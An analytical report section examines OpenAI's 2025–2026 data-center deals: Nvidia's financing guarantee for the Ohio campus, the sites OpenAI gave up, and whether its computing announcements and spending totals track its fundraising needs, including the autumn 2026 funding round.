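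Nvidia had considered a much larger guarantee. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) reported in July that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion, and Nvidia's shares dropped 4.5% that morning. Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, reported that the figure had fallen to less than $120 billion on August 14 and was $105 billion when the companies signed three days later.

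The cut looks less drastic per gigawatt. Patrizio (2026), in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*, reported that the smaller guarantee covered only the first phase, about half of the campus, and that the companies would consider the rest later. If the $250 billion was meant for all 8 GW, it came to about $31 billion per gigawatt. The final guarantee comes to about $25 billion per gigawatt, a fifth less. Alan Howard, an analyst at Omdia, told Patrizio that the original risk had made Nvidia's investors very nervous.

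In return, Nvidia gets a large customer that cannot easily switch. Nvidia expects each generation of equipment for the first 4.25 GW to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion, and the lease is long enough for several generations. Revenue from one generation would exceed the most Nvidia could owe under the guarantee, though it also has to cover the cost of making the chips.

*NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center* (Burke, 2026) argued that Nvidia had bought exclusivity and closed OpenAI's largest announced campus to AMD and Broadcom. Burke warned that Nvidia could do the same at other sites, which would make its credit an "allocation weapon". He thought the restriction applied to all 8 GW, while Hong described Nvidia as the exclusive supplier for the first phase. Either way, the restriction limits OpenAI's choices, since OpenAI cannot use the part of the site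 that Nvidia controls for processors it is buying from AMD or developing with Broadcom.

Gilbert and Newbery's argument that a monopolist will outbid a newcomer fits Nvidia better than OpenAI. Nvidia dominates the market for AI processors, so if it keeps AMD out of a site, it can expect to make most of the sales AMD loses. OpenAI would have to share the benefit of a weakened Anthropic with Google and others.

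Pre-emption is also much cheaper for Nvidia because Nvidia wants the site occupied by a tenant that needs chips. Nvidia said it could find another tenant if OpenAI left, and it listed AI labs among the candidates. It therefore has no reason to help OpenAI keep the campus idle, and if OpenAI did not use the campus, Nvidia would have good reason to offer it to Anthropic or Meta.

OpenAI's favorable terms could still suggest supply denial. It has a claim on 8 GW well into the 2030s and starts paying only as capacity is completed, so it has tied up a rare site at little immediate cost. That is close to what one would expect from a company trying to deny supply. But OpenAI will owe rent once the buildings are ready, which makes leaving them empty expensive. The campus also cannot have caused Anthropic's shortage in 2026, because its first part will not open until 2028.

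Nvidia has reserved sites elsewhere too. Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA’s Reported $50B Lease and the Nuclear-Powered AI Factory* describes a Texas campus that Nvidia is reportedly leasing for up to $50.2 billion if it takes every renewal. Nvidia had also stepped in at Abilene, Texas, in the spring of 2026, after OpenAI declined to expand there.

### Sites that OpenAI gave up

At Abilene, the flagship Stargate site, Crusoe is building eight data centers for Oracle and OpenAI with a total capacity of about 1.2 GW. The companies discussed adding roughly 0.6 GW next door but dropped the idea in March 2026, after talks dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). Sachin Katti, who runs computing infrastructure at OpenAI, said the company had decided to put the capacity elsewhere.

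Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* gives another reason. Power for the expansion was about a year away, and by then Nvidia would be selling its much more efficient Rubin chips. OpenAI would have been paying for older Blackwell chips in buildings that did not yet have the power to run them. The original eight buildings and Oracle's wider 4.5 GW agreement were unaffected.

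Tom's Hardware also cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia, to keep AMD's chips out, paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to hold the space and then approached Meta about leasing it. Microsoft eventually took the site. *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (O'Brien, 2026) reported on March 27 that Crusoe would build two data centers there for Microsoft, with a 900-megawatt power plant.

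This was a lot of computing to pass up. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026) projects that the two buildings will open in late 2027 with 672 megawatts for computing equipment and the equivalent of nearly 1.5 million H100 chips. That is about 85% of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

OpenAI also passed up capacity in Norway. It discussed using a data center in Narvik that its partners had marketed as part of Stargate, but never reached an agreement with the developer, Nscale. In April Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 more Nvidia Rubin chips there, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026).

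OpenAI paused its British project the same month. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted better conditions on regulation and energy costs before going ahead. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* suggests that wider uncertainties might be the real cause. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* had said only that the company would "explore" using up to 8,000 processors in early 2026 and perhaps 31,000 later. At the ratio of chips to power that Nvidia gives for Ohio, 31,000 processors would need only about 0.09 GW.

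The British pause is weak evidence about supply denial, because the project was small and no rival is known to have taken OpenAI's place. Abilene is more revealing, because a $150 million deposit let Nvidia hold the site long enough to influence who got it. OpenAI, which raised $122 billion around that time, could have paid a similar sum to keep Meta and Microsoft waiting. That is far less than the billions of dollars assumed in earlier examples for denying rivals a gigawatt, but OpenAI does not appear to have tried it.

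This is limited evidence, for several reasons. OpenAI had never signed a lease for the expansion, so it could not choose the next tenant. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and rents it computing capacity, which makes it a less threatening neighbor than Anthropic would be. A company trying to deny supply might also give up sites that rivals could replace and concentrate on scarcer inputs such as memory. Meta, for example, found more than twice as much capacity from the same developer within three months.

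Suppose OpenAI had a 20% chance of giving up the Abilene site if supply denial was its main motive and a 60% chance if it was not. An observer who had thought there was a 20% chance that supply denial was the main motive should lower that estimate to about 8%. Giving up the Norway site should hardly change the estimate further, because OpenAI gave up both sites within weeks of each other and probably for related reasons.

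OpenAI was not cutting back on computing overall. In July it announced a 3.2 GW data center in Georgia, where it will lead the design and financing, and a month later it signed the Ohio lease. These deals fit Katti's explanation that OpenAI had moved its plans elsewhere. It gave up a site that did not suit its schedule for much larger ones that did, leaving the first site for a competitor to use.

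## Whether announcements and spending totals follow the need for capital

OpenAI dropped the Abilene expansion in March 2026, the same month it finished raising $122 billion, so lack of cash was probably not the reason. If the fundraising explanation is right and OpenAI enlarges its plans when it wants money, its large announcements should tend to come just before it sells shares, and its stated spending totals should change with investors' mood.

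### Two years of announcements and funding

The table puts OpenAI's main computing announcements beside its funding rounds, share sales and steps toward an IPO. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) gives the dates for the early 2026 round. The figures for the latest round come mostly from Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) and Dina's *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (2026).

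| Date | Computing | Funding and IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Jan 21, 2025 | Stargate, $500 billion intended | |
| Mar 31, 2025 | | $40 billion round at a $300 billion valuation |
| Jul 22, 2025 | Oracle, up to 4.5 GW | |
| Sep 22, 2025 | Nvidia letter, at least 10 GW | |
| Oct 1, 2025 | Samsung and SK hynix letters | |
| Oct 2, 2025 | | Employees sell $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation |
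| Oct 6, 2025 | AMD, 6 GW | |
| Oct 13, 2025 | Broadcom, 10 GW | |
| Oct 28, 2025 | Microsoft, $250 billion | |
| Nov 3, 2025 | Amazon, $38 billion | |
| Feb 27, 2026 | Amazon, $100 billion more | $110 billion round at $730 billion before the new money |
| Mar 31, 2026 | | Round closes at $122 billion, for a valuation of $852 billion |
| Jun 2026 | | Confidential IPO filing |
| Jul 2026 | Georgia site, 3.2 GW | |
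| Aug 17, 2026 | Ohio lease, about 8 GW | |
| Sep 15, 2026 | | First reports of talks on a new round |
| Oct 30, 2026 | Option to lease capacity in the Gulf | Funding target cut to about $20 billion |
| Nov 6, 2026 | | First $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation |
| Nov 2026 | TensorWave, 0.46 GW | |

OpenAI announced five large agreements between September 22 and October 28, 2025. The timing looks suspicious because, during those weeks, its current and former employees sold shares at a price that made the company one of the most valuable private companies in the world.

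But Fortune (2025) observed in November 2025 that Altman's strategy "requires near-constant fundraising", so some announcements can be expected to fall near funding events by coincidence. Six funding events stand out in the 704 days between January 1, 2025 and December 5, 2026: the March 2025 round, the employees' share sale, the announcement and the closing of the next round, the IPO filing, and the first $11 billion of the latest round. Of the 704 days, 336 were within 30 days of at least one of these events, so an announcement on a randomly chosen day would have had a 48% chance of looking like part of a fundraising campaign.

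OpenAI made ten large announcements with partners in this period: Stargate, Oracle, Nvidia, the memory makers, AMD, Broadcom, Microsoft, two with Amazon, and the Ohio lease. Six came within 30 days of a funding event. If the dates were random, the average would be 4.8, and six or more would fall that close about a third of the time.

The result also changes a great deal with the definition of a funding event.

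| What counts | Share of all days | Announcements, out of 10 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days either side of the six events | 48% | 6 | 4.8 |
| The same, plus the first reports of talks in September 2026 | 55% | 7 | 5.5 |
| The same six events without the employees' share sale | 39% | 1 | 3.9 |
| Only the 30 days up to and including each of the six events | 26% | 3 | 2.6 |

Five of the six matches in the first row depend on the employees' share sale, which brought OpenAI no money. The sale set a valuation that later investors would have in mind. However, the AMD, Broadcom and Microsoft announcements came after the sale, too late to affect its price, and newspapers had been reporting talks at a $500 billion valuation since August, before the Nvidia letter. The sixth match, Amazon's extra $100 billion, came with Amazon's investment, so the timing was not a coincidence.

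OpenAI does not always choose the date of an announcement, either. It signed its agreement with Oracle in July 2025, but investors learned the deal's size in September, when Oracle reported its quarterly results and the *Wall Street Journal* linked most of Oracle's $455 billion in contracted future revenue to OpenAI. Oracle's shares rose 36% in a day, Nolan (2025) reported in *Why OpenAI’s $300 billion deal with Oracle has set the ‘AI bubble’*. No other OpenAI deal produced nearly as large a reaction, and Oracle's reporting calendar determined its timing. Dating the agreement to September instead of July would add one match to every row of the table except the third.

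### What became of the Nvidia letter

Nvidia's letter of intent is the best case to follow from beginning to end, because it was large and public and the companies later replaced it. Nvidia was to invest up to $100 billion in stages, as each gigawatt came into use. Analysts thought the plan could bring Nvidia as much as $500 billion in revenue, according to *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed* (Roytburg, 2025). Nvidia's shares rose 4% on the news.

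Nvidia was more careful with its own shareholders, warning in its next quarterly filing that it might never reach a definitive agreement with OpenAI. On December 2 its finance chief, Colette Kress, told a conference that the companies still had not completed one. She added that Nvidia had included nothing from the plan in its sales outlook of roughly $500 billion for its current and next chips in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI was still getting Nvidia's processors through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, although Kress said OpenAI wanted to buy them directly.

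Tech Times reported that the negotiations stalled in late January 2026 and that some people inside Nvidia doubted OpenAI's business model. A month later Nvidia committed $30 billion for OpenAI shares, in the same round as Amazon and SoftBank. The investment did not depend on how much capacity OpenAI had running. At the same time, OpenAI made binding commitments to use Nvidia's Rubin systems.

Huang said on March 4 that the $100 billion investment was "probably not in the cards", partly because OpenAI was preparing for an IPO. He expected the $30 billion to be Nvidia's last investment in OpenAI before the IPO. Altman called reports of a rift "insanity" and said OpenAI would remain a "gigantic customer". Skeptics can answer that the letter had already served its purpose by generating months of headlines about a $100 billion partnership that neither company was bound to carry out.

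Huang's reason is plausible but incomplete. Nvidia would have been buying OpenAI shares in stages for years, which is awkward once a company is listed and its share price changes daily. But an approaching IPO does not explain why people at Nvidia had doubts in January. The IPO and those doubts may both have contributed.

Nvidia's investment fell from $100 billion to $30 billion, which reduced OpenAI's funding but not necessarily its computing plans. OpenAI may even have preferred the new deal, because Nvidia committed the $30 billion before any of the planned capacity existed. Under the original deal, if Nvidia had paid in equal installments, OpenAI would have received $10 billion for each gigawatt, starting in the second half of 2026 at the earliest, and would have needed three working gigawatts to collect $30 billion. A company short of cash has good reason to take less money sooner, especially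 if it doubts that the later installments will come.

OpenAI still wanted the machines after most of Nvidia's investment disappeared, which suggests that the investment was not the main reason for the 10 GW plan. In August it leased the Ohio campus, where Nvidia's chips will fill at least the first 4.25 GW. But Nvidia supported that lease with a guarantee, so it was still helping OpenAI in a different form. The letter therefore shows that OpenAI was willing to announce a very large plan before the terms were settled, but not that 10 GW was more than it wanted.

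### Four spending totals

OpenAI's total for computing has changed several times, and critics read the changes as a sign that the numbers mean little. Fortune (2025) reported that in September 2025 the company expected to spend more than $150 billion on computing from 2025 through 2030. On November 6 Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors it was targeting around $600 billion by 2030, which many people took as a retreat. The *Financial Times* then obtained a presentation OpenAI had prepared in July for a computing deal. According to Stan, it contained a figure of about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030.

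These figures cover different periods and different things. Altman's total combined contracts with looser agreements such as the Nvidia letter. OpenAI described the February figure as spending on computing and the July figure as spending on computing power and infrastructure. Stan cautions that this wider category may account for part of the 43% difference.

A rough way to compare them is to ask how fast spending would have to grow. Suppose spending starts at Brockman's figure of $50 billion for 2026 and grows by the same percentage each year, and that Altman's eight years run from 2026 to 2033.

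| Date | Total | Period | Average per year | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Eight years | $175 billion | 34% |
| Feb 2026 | $600 billion | 2026–2030 | $120 billion | 45% |
| Jul 2026 | $856 billion | 2026–2030 | $171 billion | 64% |

On these assumptions, an eight-year plan costing $1.4 trillion would reach only about $490 billion by the end of 2030, because most of the spending would come in the last three years. The later plan set a higher target of $600 billion for the same date. The calculation could be wrong if OpenAI had meant to spend most of the $1.4 trillion early, as the Oracle contract suggests, but the difference between the two totals is not good evidence of a cut.

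The September 2025 forecast is a more serious problem for OpenAI because it was about a ninth of the total that Altman gave two months later. The fundraising explanation predicts that a private forecast would be well below the public number. But the forecast cannot have covered all of OpenAI's plans. The Oracle contract, which OpenAI announced in July, would alone cost $240 billion by the end of 2030, at $60 billion a year from 2027, so the forecast either left out some computing or predated the deal.

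### Forecasts of cash burn

Forecasts of how much cash OpenAI will use are a better guide to its need for capital. The Decoder published three sets of yearly forecasts that The Information first reported. The table shows each set's total for 2026 to 2030, followed by the two later figures from Stan.

| Forecast made | Cash flow, 2026–2030 |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | +$14 billion |
| Third quarter of 2025 | −$69 billion |
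| First quarter of 2026 | −$179 billion |
| May 2026 | About −$305 billion |
| July 2026 | −$278 billion |

In early 2025 OpenAI expected to generate slightly more cash than it used over those five years, but eighteen months later it expected to need $278 billion in outside funding. The last two figures measure free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment. The earlier ones may use a slightly different definition.

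Stan points out that the forecast improved by $27 billion between May and July even though the computing total had gone up. The computing total rose between February and July, however, so the two changes don't cover the same months and their combination isn't necessarily odd.

From the first quarter of 2026 to July, the expected cash burn rose by about $99 billion, while the computing total rose by $256 billion.

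Someone has to cover the difference, and Stan notes that partners are financing much of the construction, which keeps that spending out of OpenAI's cash flow. Higher revenue would also help. In November 2025 Fortune reported that OpenAI expected about $200 billion in revenue in 2030, and the forecast in the July presentation was $350 billion. If revenue grows at a constant annual rate from the $36 billion that OpenAI expected for 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, it will total about $760 billion over the five years. That would cover almost nine tenths of the computing bill if OpenAI had no other costs.

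OpenAI's stated spending totals have not always followed its need for capital. Between the autumn of 2025 and February 2026, the headline total fell by $800 billion while the expected cash burn grew by $110 billion. If OpenAI enlarged its plans whenever it needed more money, the total would have risen. From February to July both figures rose, as one would expect if OpenAI planned to build more and to borrow or sell shares to pay for it.

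### Fitting both rises and cuts

Supporters of the fundraising explanation can account for the lower February total by saying that investors' preferences had changed. Fortune reported that by November 2025 investors were punishing technology companies over their AI spending. OpenAI gave out the lower total on February 20, a week before it announced its $110 billion round. On this account, OpenAI adjusts its public totals according to whether investors want growth or restraint, and shares the real figure only with its suppliers.

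An explanation that fits either result gains no support from seeing one of them. Suppose a strict version of the fundraising explanation gives an 80% chance that OpenAI's next public total will be higher, and that an honest OpenAI would be equally likely to raise or lower it. An observer who started at even odds between the two should put the strict version at 29% after a cut. Under a looser version, in which OpenAI might do either, a cut has the same 50% chance as it would if OpenAI were honest, so the observer should stay at 50%.

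Supporters of the fundraising explanation can make it testable by measuring investors' mood separately, for instance by the share prices of companies that spend heavily on AI. If the explanation is right, public totals should fall after those shares drop, but private totals should not. The February and July figures fit this pattern, but OpenAI may instead have raised its plans between those months because sales were growing quickly, or used a broader definition in July.

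OpenAI also had reason to make its needs and revenue look large in the July presentation, because a supplier or landlord reading it would want a customer with large needs and enough revenue to pay for them. It had less freedom to exaggerate there than in a public interview, since a business partner can examine the figures before signing and may be able to sue over false ones. Still, the presentation does not settle the matter as an internal forecast would.

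If OpenAI already expected in February to spend $856 billion, it understated its plans to investors by about 30%. That would be misleading, but the original accusation was the opposite, that OpenAI announces more computing than it means to buy.

### The funding round of autumn 2026

Investors' mood changed sharply in October 2026, which makes that autumn a useful test. Dina's *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (2026) reports that in September investors had approached OpenAI with an offer at a $1.2 trillion valuation, and that the company thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion. OpenAI justified the higher price by demand for its coding tool, Codex, and by its newest models, not by the size of its data centers.

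OpenAI set out to raise up to $30 billion. According to the *Financial Times*, it asked for a $1.4 trillion valuation, while two investors told Reuters it had wanted $1.5 trillion. Then AI shares began to fall, some investors reduced their commitments, and in late October OpenAI lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion and the target to about $20 billion. It had $11 billion by November 6 and $15 billion by November 12, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). EconoTimes reported that the round was still open on December 1.

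Though disappointing, the new valuation was still 47% above the one from March and about 35 times OpenAI's expected revenue for the year. The multiples for the 2024 round and the 2025 share sale were 42 and 38, so OpenAI's valuation had again grown almost as fast as its revenue. The missing $10 billion would matter more. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (Woo, *OpenAI Burned $3.7 Billion in First Three Months of 2026*), but it forecast burning $57 billion in 2027, and at that rate $10 billion would last about nine weeks. Even if OpenAI raises the full $20 billion, that and the $122 billion from March would cover only about half of the $278 billion it expects to burn by 2030.

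An IPO could have raised more capital, but OpenAI had already put it off. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported in June that Altman was holding out for a higher valuation. That cannot be the whole reason, because by September investors were offering more than $1 trillion. Altman then called it "an ill-advised moment to go public", and *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported that he did not blame the markets. A delay also postpones when OpenAI has to publish its contracts. That would suit a company with inflated totals, but also one that wanted to keep its prices from competitors.

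The fall in AI shares had to do with limits on data center construction as well as money. On November 5 the Nasdaq lost about 5.5%, CoreWeave about 10% and its competitor Nebius about 15%, after several candidates who favored restrictions on data centers won American elections. 字母榜's *风口浪尖的数据中心，开始放低姿态* (2026) cites an estimate by UBS analysts that possible construction bans could affect about 30% of the new American capacity expected in 2028. The next governor of Texas, where OpenAI has its flagship site, had proposed pausing new projects until the state legislature wrote rules for them.

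### What OpenAI kept, cut and added

OpenAI does not appear to have canceled any large computing agreement that autumn. The Oracle contract and the Ohio lease remained in place. The company did discuss lowering its expectations for capacity in 2027 because of the election results and the risk of losing permits, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). In the same week, it made public promises about energy, water and the cost of infrastructure. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, also called these promises "commitments", although they concern how OpenAI builds and add no capacity.

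OpenAI also added some computing capacity. Its order for 457 megawatts from TensorWave was firm but fairly small. Investors from the United Arab Emirates, including the state-backed fund MGX, were likely to be the largest backers of the funding round, and Dina reported that the deal would also give OpenAI an option to lease new capacity in the region.

The Emirati option and the Amazon agreement of February are the clearest cases in which OpenAI obtained capital and computing together. In both, the investor or its partners had computing to sell, so the investor may have wanted a customer as much as OpenAI wanted money. That would have made the computing deal larger even if OpenAI exaggerated nothing to the public. The option also commits OpenAI to little, since OpenAI can let it lapse.

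If OpenAI lowered its public total whenever investors wanted restraint, it would have done so again in October and November. It asked for less money at a lower price, but it does not appear to have published a smaller spending plan. Suppose the chance of a lower total within two months of such a sell-off was 60% if the mood-following version of the fundraising explanation was true, and 20% otherwise. Seeing no lower total should then halve the odds of that version. The strict version fits no better, because OpenAI made no giant announcement to revive investors' interest when the round was going badly. American securities law limits how a company preparing for an IPO may promote itself, which could explain part of the silence. But the law had not kept OpenAI from announcing the Georgia and Ohio sites after it filed.

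Companies were also giving up tentative plans for reasons other than money. Microsoft can pay for data centers out of its profits and has no need to impress investors with a letter of intent. According to 字母榜, it signed one in March to rent up to 1.35 GW from the developer Nscale in West Virginia, but had pulled out by November 5. Microsoft was also leaving other projects that it considered too risky and sending its own staff to inspect building sites.
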